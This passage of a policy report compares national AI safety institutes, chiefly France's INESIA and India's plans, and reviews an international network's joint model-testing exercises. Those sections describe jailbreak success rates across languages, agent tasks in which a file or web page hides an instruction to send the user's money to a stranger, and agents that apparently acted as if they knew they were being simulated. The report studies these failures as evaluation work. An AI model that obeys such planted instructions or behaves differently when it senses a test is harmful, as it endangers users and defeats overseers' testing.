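Several Indian bodies had also begun to deal with AI's risks, according to evidence the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology for *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, had written a voluntary standard for checking whether an AI system treats people fairly. CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, had issued guidelines on documenting an AI system's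 design, training data and known weaknesses. The central bank had set up a committee on AI in finance. In June 2025 the government told a new committee under its principal scientific adviser to map every ministry's AI work, find projects that could be coordinated and avoid duplication.

Coordination depends on the central institute's ability to set priorities for organisations that have their own. Japan's Cabinet Office said that Japan's institute could not do this. A coordinating institute therefore needs either formal authority over its members or money that they want.

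### INESIA's members and supervisors

The French institute, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), has four members.

| Member | What it is | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | National cybersecurity agency | Security assessments of AI products and systems |
| Inria | National research institute for digital science | Research on how to evaluate AI |
| LNE | National metrology and testing laboratory | Experience of testing many kinds of AI system |
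| PEReN | Government centre of expertise on digital regulation | Technical support for regulators |

Two government bodies supervise the members. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and can give orders to one member, ANSSI, which is part of the SGDSN. The Directorate General for Enterprises (DGE) belongs to the economy ministry and promotes French business. This structure is much simpler than Japan's.

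The supervisors want AI tested for different reasons. The security secretariat needs to know what could harm the country, and the enterprise directorate wants companies and the public to feel safe using AI. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, stressed the second reason at the launch, saying that understanding models would "build trust" and let everyone use AI with confidence, Indiplomacy reported. LNE lists three missions for the institute: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, making advanced models secure, and supporting regulation. Only the work on securing advanced models is close to the British institute's core work.

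*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, also focused on trust when it presented INESIA as a first in Europe. That is true only of the European Union, since Britain had founded its institute 15 months earlier.

France described itself as having an AI safety institute before it created INESIA. ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024*, a review of the national AI strategy, said that France was the only EU country in the international network "and thus" had an institute. France joined the network first, and the government then arranged its agencies to fit that membership. LNE dates INESIA's founding to 31 January 2025, the day of the inauguration, while the Sénat gives 3 February.

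### No posts and no budget line

The Sénat's analysis mentions INESIA once, in a passage on the government's AI projects, and shows no posts or money for it. The 18 new posts at SGDSN, which helps to run the institute, are for the secretariat as a whole. Three went to Viginum, its service for detecting foreign interference online. SGDSN was also taking on a good deal of new cybersecurity work, mostly through ANSSI, which had to prepare to enforce two European laws, one on the security of important organisations and one on the security of digital products. Some of the remaining 15 people may spend time on AI evaluation, but the budget doesn't assign them to it.

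INESIA has no identifiable full-time staff or new money of its own, though its members have plenty of staff and money. This matters when the members are busy, because an evaluator employed by ANSSI or LNE will normally do that employer's work first.

LNE says that France 2030, a large state investment programme, supports the institute. It gives no amount, and France 2030's backing for AI has been slow to turn into spending. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state had planned to spend €1.1 billion on the second phase of its AI strategy, from 2023 to 2025, a third less than first announced. By the end of June 2025 it had used only 35% of that money, which the court blamed on slow starts in most of the schemes. The court also judged that the governance of AI policy remained complex, although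 it found examples of successful coordination with other France 2030 programmes. The institute, with two supervisors and four members, was unlikely to simplify that governance.

The one clear sum for evaluation belongs to Inria. In October 2026, LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems. That is about £12 million, less than a fifth of what the British institute receives in one year, and the programme would probably spend it over several years. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy head for science, had already described the programme to members of parliament in April, in a hearing published as Opecst's *Où va l'IA* (2026). INESIA contributes to the programme, but the programme comes from a funding agency that Inria runs, so the €13.5 million is not INESIA's own budget.

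The regulators that INESIA is supposed to support are short of people too. CNIL, the data protection authority, estimated that it needed 15 more posts in 2026, and warned the Sénat that it had received nothing extra for its work under the EU's AI Act. The senator who reviewed the budget proposed giving it ten. A shared institute should in principle help most here, since one team of technical experts could serve several regulators, but this puts more demands on the same people at LNE and PEReN.

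### What the members have produced

LNE's 1,500 evaluations are the largest body of testing by any organisation connected with the six institutes. Nearly all of them predate INESIA, so they show what France could do before it had an institute. They cover many kinds of system, and testing a robot's vision or a translation program takes different skills from testing whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack. Still, after 15 years of this work, LNE knows how to design a fair test, repeat it and report the uncertainty in the result, all of which the newer institutes have had to learn.

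The members had also worked together before. In February 2025 they published *Développer la confiance dans l’IA* (2025) for the Paris summit. ANSSI led this analysis of the cyber risks of AI, and experts from Inria, LNE and PEReN took part. Foreign partners, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, signed the English version.

Four agencies produced a document that other governments were willing to sign, and supporters of coordination could call this a success. But it appeared within weeks of INESIA's launch, so the agencies must have done most of the work beforehand. CNIL and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, also contributed, though neither is a member of INESIA. French agencies could evidently cooperate on AI security without an institute, so INESIA needs to add work that they would not have done otherwise.

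The Inria programme is the best candidate. Gerbeau told the hearing that evaluating AI models and their security was still a very open subject, and was now INESIA's responsibility. He said researchers had made little progress on guarantees for AI that learns from statistics, despite years of talk about trustworthy AI. If he is right, France first needs better science, because a large team of evaluators would be applying methods that nobody fully trusts.

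Inria is particularly strong in proving software correct. French researchers developed Rocq, a proof assistant, or program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. An Inria team has used such methods to certify an entire compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. A proof covers every input, while a test covers only those someone tried. Gerbeau wanted to combine proof assistants with the AI tools that now write much of the world's software. Laurent Simon, a professor at Bordeaux who spoke at the same hearing, went further and said he trusted only what had been proved. He expected AI-written code to be as tangled as a plate of spaghetti and perhaps written only to pass its tests.

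This could become a distinctive French contribution, but it covers only part of the problem. Proving that a program is correct requires an exact specification of what it should do. Nobody can yet write one for "does not help a terrorist", so dangerous abilities have to be assessed by trying the model out. French bodies get some practice at this in the international network's joint tests, but none of the work described above evaluates a frontier model's most dangerous abilities. On the four steps of testing ability, France, like South Korea, can run its own tests on systems that are already available. South Korea's institute employs its own evaluators, while those in France work for the members.

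### India's hub and spokes

India's plan is looser. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI development programme, would "incubate" the institute and set it up on a hub-and-spoke model. Universities, research institutes and companies would join the hub by taking on projects from the Mission's "Safe and Trusted" programme. The spokes are therefore the grant recipients, and the hub is whichever unit in the Mission selects and supervises them.

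A month earlier, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, had asked whether the institute would be an adviser or a regulator, and whether the government had decided how to select its members. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), described the Mission's work on computing, training, data and start-ups, and listed 27 planned data laboratories by town. It answered neither of O'Brien's questions, and on the institute reported only that the government had consulted companies, academics and civil society about its scope and how it should operate.

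The standing committee's report of March 2026 contains longer replies from the ministry, but they leave the institute's status unclear. In one, the ministry lists "Launched AI Safety Institute" among the Mission's achievements in its first year. In another, it says India "will establish" the institute as a centre for research on AI safety. The replies may conflict less than they appear to, because the committee gathered evidence for more than a year and the second reply probably dates from early 2025. That reply mentions that a public consultation begun in January 2025 had recently closed.

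Later descriptions are also inconsistent. In February 2026 a document from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) listed the institute, an AI Governance Group and an expert committee on technology and policy among several new institutions that India was establishing. The next month the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute was already working to connect universities, start-ups, companies and public bodies. India was not on the international network's July 2026 member list.

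The government does not name a director or give a staff count in any of these accounts. The Mission itself has a chief executive and a chief operating officer, and replaced both in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO*. The Mission is a division of the Digital India Corporation, which answers to the ministry, so a hub inside the Mission would be at least three levels below the minister.

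The institute has no budget line either. The ministry gave the committee a full breakdown of the Mission's five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million rupees). The Safe and Trusted programme gets ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2%. Computing gets ₹4,563 crore, and overheads and contingencies get ₹103 crore, five times as much as the Safe and Trusted programme.

The safety money averages ₹4.1 crore a year, or about £340,000 at ₹120 to the pound. Britain's institute has roughly that much for each member of staff. India's grants must come out of the same money, and the government wants the programme to produce 25 tools and frameworks. Dividing the entire safety budget among them would provide about £68,000 each and leave nothing for the hub. The Mission may pay the hub's staff out of overheads, which would make the true total higher, but it has not published a figure.

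### What the grants pay for

India's government chose its first eight projects before it announced the institute. More than 2,000 organisations had responded to its call for proposals on ten subjects. The projects involve 11 organisations, mostly universities and technical institutes, plus a company, a civic technology group and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which takes part in three projects. In a second round, the government asked for tools to label AI-generated content, detect deepfakes, assess risks and stress-test AI systems. The total number of projects later rose to 13.

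The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is studying "machine unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular material. A model trained on private records or dangerous instructions may repeat them, and the surest remedy, retraining it without them, costs about as much as the original training. Researchers have to remove the material without damaging the model's other abilities, then show that the knowledge is gone and not just harder to extract. A reliable method would be useful for frontier models as well as for privacy.

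Researchers at IIT Roorkee are trying to remove bias from data before a model is trained on it. Suppose a bank's old loan records include few women, and the bank refused most of them. A model trained on those records could learn to refuse women. The team has developed an early method that balances a dataset by both the outcome, such as approval or refusal, and a sensitive characteristic, such as sex. The wider project also aims to generate artificial records that could fill gaps in the data. When the committee asked about progress on the eight projects, the ministry gave a result only for this one.

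Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms, in which people affected by a system help examine it, for example by pointing out harms its designers had not considered. The university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham is working with the Telecommunication Engineering Centre on Track-LLM, a framework for testing the transparency and risks of large language models. Of the first eight projects, Track-LLM is the closest to an AI safety institute's usual work.

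The projects suit a government that worries more about unfair decisions and fake videos than about rogue models. Indian voters and welfare claimants may well encounter the first two sooner. The grants also spread skills among universities, which can use them for other work. But the hub still has to turn the tools into a testing programme by deciding which models to run them on, comparing the results and publishing them.

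Testing AI models in Indian languages is a promising task for India's institute, and no other country is as well placed to do it. At the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, AI companies pledged to evaluate their models in more languages and to work with local organisations on languages that existing tests cover poorly. India has 22 officially recognised languages, and Bhashini, its national translation programme, works with more than 70 research institutes. A hub with a handful of staff could choose the languages, give every spoke the same test and negotiate with the companies.

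### What the Mission's budget cut shows

In February 2025 the government gave the IndiaAI Mission ₹2,000 crore for financial year 2025–26. It later cut this to ₹800 crore (about £67 million), which is still about as much as Britain spends on its AI safety institute in a year. The figures in the table come from Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) and, for the first year's budget and revision, from Informist's *Amid DeepSeek shock, IndiaAI Mission gets INR 20 bln for FY26* (2025).

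| Financial year | Original budget (₹ crore) | Revised (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | Not in these sources |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

The 60% cut does not show whether the Mission reduced AI safety spending, because the budget figure covers the whole Mission and is not divided by programme. Computing, finance for start-ups, and a centre for developing Indian models account for 82% of the five-year plan. A cut of ₹1,200 crore must have fallen mainly on these three programmes, because safety had only ₹20 crore for all five years. An average year's safety spending would take 0.5% of the reduced budget, so the Mission could have paid every safety grant in full, though it could also have paid none of them.

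The Mission has been slow to spend. Its total spending in 2024–25 was ₹19.24 crore, or 3.5% of its original budget for the year. That is less than its five-year allocation for safety alone, so very little can have reached the eight projects by March 2025. Even if the Mission spends its full budget in each of the next two years, it will have used about 18% of the five-year total after three years.

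A parliamentary committee put some of the blame on the ministry. According to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives*, the committee was concerned that the ministry could not persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money, and criticised unrealistic budgets and late payments. *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays* adds that the ministry had not spent all of its allocations, which would have made the finance ministry harder to persuade. The same article reports a 50% cut to the Mission's budget for 2026–27, which is measured against the original ₹2,000 crore, but the new budget is 25% higher than the revised ₹800 crore.

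The original division of the money is better evidence of the government's priorities than the cut. Ten evaluators at ₹50 lakh (₹5 million, or about £42,000) a year each would cost ₹5 crore, which is more than the safety programme's yearly average but well under 1% of the Mission's reduced budget. India could have afforded a small testing team at any point since 2024 but chose to spend on computing and applications. That choice fits the Takshashila Institution's finding that all 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech concerned its use in fields such as farming, education and government services.

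### Who would run the test

Coordination is hardest when a worrying model appears and a minister needs an answer within days. Britain has a simple arrangement in which one institute employs the evaluators and its directors write to the prime minister.

France has a clear chain of command for cyberattacks, in which the prime minister would turn to SGDSN, which would instruct ANSSI. This arrangement predates INESIA and can work quickly. When a series of AI-assisted mathematical results raised questions about the codes that protect data, ANSSI published an opinion on their consequences for cryptography within days, in its own name. The opinion required experts to read other people's work, but testing a model also requires a settled method. In August 2026 ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products containing AI, and it was looking for a contractor to give a second opinion on its approach to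 future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). Seeking outside criticism is good practice, but it also suggests that ANSSI, INESIA's security member, was still working out how to do these evaluations 19 months after INESIA's launch.

For other dangers, it is less clear who should respond. None of the four members specialises in biological or chemical weapons, so INESIA would have to consult outside experts, presumably from the defence ministry, about a model that might help someone make one. A model that was good at political manipulation would interest Viginum, which is part of SGDSN but not an INESIA member. If the worry was that a popular model gave businesses unreliable answers, LNE would be the natural tester and the DGE the natural supervisor. INESIA's two supervisors would have to agree on who should act, and the organisation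 they chose would have to put other work aside.

Anthropic's Mythos model gave France a real case to respond to in April 2026. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a short note from a government advisory council, observed that reactions ranged from panic to denial and offered first thoughts on what the model meant for cybersecurity. Such advice helps ministers stay calm, but it does not replace testing the model. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that President Macron invited researchers, practitioners and business people to the Élysée in November to discuss AI security.

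INESIA cannot order a company to hand over a model, but France, unlike the other five countries, is covered by the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission powers over the developers of the most capable models. Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, reported in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI under the Act. The report comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. If it is right, the most important tests for France may take place at the European level, and INESIA would be most useful supplying the EU with methods and people.

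In India, the call to examine a new model would have to come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which could request an examination but not order one. The ministry told the standing committee that India had yet to pass any law specifically on AI, and ThePrint reported that none was imminent. For a cyber threat, the ministry would probably turn to CERT-In, which it controls and which has run an international exercise on AI-enabled attacks. For anything else, the Mission's chief executive would have to find a willing university, since the published plan does not oblige grant-holders to drop their projects and examine a new model.

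India would at least have the computing power to test models. In its first year the Mission secured more than 34,000 GPUs for Indian researchers and companies, mostly by approving cloud providers that rent them out. South Korea's institute has five GPU servers. If each holds eight chips, as is common, India could match them with about 0.1% of its supply. A model that anyone can download could be running on Indian machines the same day, but the government has not said who would test it.

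## Joint tests: how far small institutes can share the work

All six countries except India belong to an international network that tests AI models jointly. The network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Singapore and Britain ran most of the tests, while other members mainly supplied translations, native-language judgement and analysis. The members learned a lot about how to test models, but little that would help a government decide what to do about a new one.

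### The case for dividing the work

A frontier model is much the same in Tokyo, Toronto and Paris. If Britain has already built a good test of whether models can break into computer networks, other countries gain little by building their own. On this view, each institute should specialise in what it does best and use its partners' methods and results for the rest. An institute with 30 staff could then be useful without growing to the 200 that Britain's has.

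The network's founders made this argument from the start. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, wrote in its 2024 launch fact sheet that the network would help members "harmonize approaches and minimize duplication of resources". Singapore's IMDA has applied the same reasoning to multilingual testing.

Small institutes can share the work only if they can trust their partners' results and each has something to offer that the others lack.

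### From safety to measurement

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the American institute as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the same ten still belonged in July 2026. They set themselves four tasks: researching AI safety, developing good testing practices, finding common ways to interpret tests, and including other countries. They also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, which came from individual governments, philanthropies and an industry-backed fund rather than a shared budget.

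| Meeting | Main outcome |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Founding of the network; results of a pilot test |
| Paris, February 2025 | Summary of the multilingual exercise |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Report on the exercise with AI agents |
| San Diego, December 2025 | New name; Britain becomes coordinator |
| India, February 2026 | Eight points of agreement on evaluation |
| Seoul, July 2026 | First guide to good practice |

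In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the UK government said that priorities were changing and that the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology, but it did not explain why the members had dropped "safety" from the name. A name about measurement was probably easier for the British and American governments to support, since Britain's institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

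The United States stayed in the network, and NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation was meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". A government that uses the network to shape international standards has less reason to share its testing work there.

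The eight points of February 2026 are mostly sound scientific habits. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- publish enough detail for others to repeat it
- adjust the test to its purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its everyday performance
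- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short
- report each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that policymakers can understand
- state how uncertain the results are and make the test realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

The members did not agree on how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, what to prioritise on a limited budget, or how much to reveal about tests of dangerous abilities.

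The guide that followed in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators such as testing companies. It covers tests that software can mark, often with a language model as the grader. The network advises evaluators to check the grader against human judgement on a representative sample, and to avoid tests so easy that all the best models get similar scores. The guide also explains how to bring out a model's full ability, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

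The guide leaves out red teaming, most problems specific to testing agents, and studies of whether a model helps people with a task more than an internet search would. Those subjects are much closer to the British institute's work on dangerous abilities. The network plans to turn to agents next.

Members also wrote articles on the questions left open in February. France's INESIA wrote about limited resources, and the AI Security Institute summarises its advice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, start with a test that needs few resources, and go deeper only if that test finds something. This is a useful standard for judging the network's own exercises.

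### Three institutes, one arithmetic test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and their experts met weekly to compare their work. One test consisted of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Another consisted of questions about short texts, and included questions with no answer to check whether the model would invent one.

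The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) gives the scores. The reading score, F1, combines the share of the correct answer that the model included with the share of the model's response that was correct.

| Institute | Arithmetic, correct answers | Reading, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
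| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, yet Singapore's first arithmetic score was 6.5 percentage points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to how each institute's software picked out the final number. After they aligned these settings, the two scores were almost the same.

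The reading scores differed because the American team had spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Neither kind of score is wrong, but a minister who saw only one could not tell how much help the model had been given.

The network acknowledged that both tests were probably too easy for current models, but that mattered little because the aim was to compare the institutes. The result does count against avoiding duplication, since the teams found the fault only because three of them had done the same work. A partner that had accepted Singapore's first score would have underrated the model.

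The American institute also tested Llama alone in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had written its worked examples in English for every language, and members concluded that native speakers could help design a fairer test.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network summarised in February 2025 and reported in full in June. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United States also took part. Australia's government borrowed researchers from its national science agency, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

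The main part of the exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still worked outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe four stages:

1. The organisers chose 699 English prompts about privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.
2. Members translated all or some of these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
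3. Singapore put the prompts to two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and had a third model grade the answers.
4. People in the member institutes read the answers in their own languages and recorded where they disagreed with the grader.

The human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and the safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japan's analysis, attacks on one model succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. The organisers had put the system's instructions and the attack in a single message, which made it harder for the models to distinguish the two, so the absolute rates may not apply to finished products.

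The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. They usually disagreed when an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, because the grader often treated the warning as proof of safety.

Japan's figures show how serious this could be. Its reviewers judged 111 of 800 answers to the questions about privacy, copyright and crime unacceptable, but the grader had accepted 59 of those 111. The grader never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so its errors here all made the models look safer than they were. The true gap may be larger, because the reviewers could see the grader's verdicts as they worked and some may have been swayed by them.

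Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, which tested hacking. It ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking challenges in English and Korean and on about 13,000 prompts from a French test, repeating everything ten times, for more than 130,000 attempts in all. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and several members, including the United States, helped with the analysis. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the network's February summary, gives no success rates for this part but says that using the same software from the start saved time compared with the pilot.

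### What a Farsi speaker noticed

Canada's institute handled Farsi and Cantonese. For Farsi, its staff machine-translated 248 of the prompts and a native speaker checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts on both models and sent back 496 answers, which one Canadian evaluator compared with the English versions.

In 21 cases the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi answer was not. When a prompt asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and telling the authorities. The Farsi answer was similar but also recommended talking to the neighbour. In another case, a model refused in both languages to reveal defence secrets, but the Farsi answer ended by recommending messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram, for passing on such information. The automated grader accepted all these answers.

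The grader also missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the beginning. The models often explained first and refused later, or offered a lawful alternative without refusing, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem rude in Farsi. The grader's count of refusals would therefore have been too low.

The marking scheme could not capture some problems. When asked about denying girls an education, one model condemned the idea in English but said only that girls could benefit from education when it answered in Farsi. The rules required the reviewer to mark both answers acceptable, but the reviewer pointed out that disagreement as mild as the Farsi answer could reinforce the prejudice.

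The machine-translated Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, so the Canadian reviewer had to rewrite much of it. One of the models answered half the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. The reviewer also found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence, because the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

Much of this depends on one person's judgement. No second reader checked the Farsi verdicts, and South Korea's reviewers found that the same person sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Britain could hire a Farsi speaker if it wanted one, but any single institute would find it hard to recruit, for only a few weeks, speakers of nine languages who also understand AI evaluation and know the local law and manners. Canada already had scientists who could do this. Work of this kind is the best argument for sharing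 the work among institutes.

### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the members published the results in July 2025. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The United States was the only member that did not participate, although the hacking tests used a version of the challenges the American centre had built.

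*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both parts. For fraud and leaks, members prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password.

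The larger, closed model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, downloadable one in 23%. These rates are far below those for plain questions in the second exercise, though the models and tasks differed. Many failures occurred on harmless tasks, and agents failed to complete about 30% of those in English.

Two automated graders marked the work this time, and both did worse than the single grader in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, the agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders treated the request as harmless. The organisers had learned from the previous round to keep the graders' verdicts separate from the reviewers' sheets, so the larger gap may partly reflect more independent reviewing.

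Translation caused a new problem because an agent's tools are programs, and a tool could stop working if a name was translated in the task but not in the tool. Members translated about 1,000 tools and could not test every function, so some of the differences between languages come from faults in the test. The organisers also ran each task only once per language and model.

The smaller institutes did more than translate:

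- Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them.
- France found that the graders were having to work out whether each task was malicious, although the organisers already knew. It wrote new instructions without that question and tried them on a model it ran itself.
- South Korea repeated the tests on six more models and at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Temperature made no significant difference, and larger models were generally safer.

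In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office ran two models on 119 challenges, ten times each. They then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, while the choice of challenges had the largest effect. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

These findings can save a small institute money. Repeating a test reduced the uncertainty until about the fifth attempt, and further attempts helped little. Success rates stopped rising before the agents had used a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), although the limit was 2.5 million. But a single attempt depends too heavily on luck, since one model solved 45 of the 79 easier challenges on some attempts and failed them on others. The same caution applies to the single runs in the fraud part. Later models may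 make better use of a larger token budget, so the savings need checking again.

### Work in pairs

The network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise of this kind. Since July 2025 its members have written guidance together and done most of their joint testing in pairs. Singapore has worked with Japan on translating safety tests, with Canada on automated judges, and with South Korea on data leaks.

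The work with South Korea grew out of the third exercise, in which agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Each institute built its own test environment to see whether differences between environments affected the findings, and the January results showed that they did.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains the method more fully. Each institute used a second language model to play the human user, giving short answers that made the agent ask for details. In South Korea's version the agent had to call on this simulated user as it would a tool, while Singapore's software made the two take turns. The simulated user sometimes swapped roles with the agent, and some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation.

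The teams also had to avoid rating an agent as safe only because it was incompetent. For example, an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak a secret in it. The evaluators therefore left out any safety condition that the agent had not got far enough to break, and counted how often this happened. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

Japan and South Korea are at an earlier stage. Their institutes held a first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. On the first day, South Korea described its policy research and model evaluations, and Japan described its trials in fields such as health care and robotics. On the second day, Japan presented JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese safety tests. Eight groups in the project cover subjects such as bias, false information, jailbreaking and agents. South Korea explained how it attacks models that handle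 images or sound as well as text. The two sides also discussed testing across languages and cultures.

The institutes said they wanted to lay a foundation for regular exchanges. They announced no joint test and signed no agreement, 日本時事新聞 reported. Still, Japan had more to contribute than in the spring. In April its Cabinet Office had said the country's institute could not carry out evaluations, but by October the institute had measured how well models could write code for cyberattacks. The downloadable GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 out of 16 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. This is a test of released models, the third of the four steps.

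### Who used the results

INESIA advises starting with the decision that a test will inform. The joint exercises were not tied to any such decision. In its February 2025 summary, the network told readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. Every model it named in the three exercises was already free to download, so no government could have stopped its release. The later reports also do not reveal which model got which score, so they are little help to a company choosing between products.

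The exercises influenced how people test. The organisers of the third exercise changed their methods because of the second, and the 2026 guide includes advice to check automated graders against human graders. The clearest outside use is by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. Its guidance on testing for weapons and hacking risks in several languages, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), cites the second exercise as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English and that automated graders can be wrong. Companies that follow the guidance may test more carefully before releasing a model, but nobody has shown that any company changed a release because of it.

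### Whether members needed one another

A single institute could have run some of the tests without the network. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages itself, so computing power was not the obstacle. Britain ran the hacking tests in the second exercise and had the staff and software to run them in the third. Academics have also studied automated graders. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports on five models in 25 languages, more languages than the network has covered. The models' verdicts agreed poorly from one language to another, scoring about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

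That kind of study can show that a grader is inconsistent, but someone who knows the language has to read the answers to determine which verdict is right, and for this the members did need one another. They also needed a second institute to repeat their tests to learn how much their own software affected the scores. The exercises also trained the smaller institutes. South Korea began by translating and reviewing, then ran its own variations, and within a year had built a complete test environment for agents. Its staff would not have learned to do that from a partner's finished report.

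The tests that small institutes would most like to borrow are the hardest to share. None of the three exercises measured whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A good test for this contains dangerous knowledge, and it loses its value if the questions leak into a model's training data. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold sensitive test questions and successful methods of attack. Close allies can exchange such material privately. A country without its own evaluators would have to trust the results, even though two competent institutes in the pilot got widely different results on school-level arithmetic.

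## Whether a small institute can test models before release

Every model named in the network's joint exercises was already free to download. To test a model before its developer launches it, an institute needs permission, called pre-release access. Britain and the United States have had this for leading American models. Japan's ruling party wants it for Japan, Singapore has been exploring ways to get it, and the director of South Korea's institute calls it an unsolved problem.

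An institute's budget is a poor guide to whether it gets early access to models. The American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on a budget of about $10 million and a staff of about 30. The British institute had several times as much money and staff, but it lost early access to new models for at least two weeks in autumn 2026 because the White House had asked the companies to wait.

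### What an early test requires

Before launch, a closed model runs only on its developer's computers, so outsiders can use it only if the developer gives them access. An institute therefore needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels cooperation. Britain has no such law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation.

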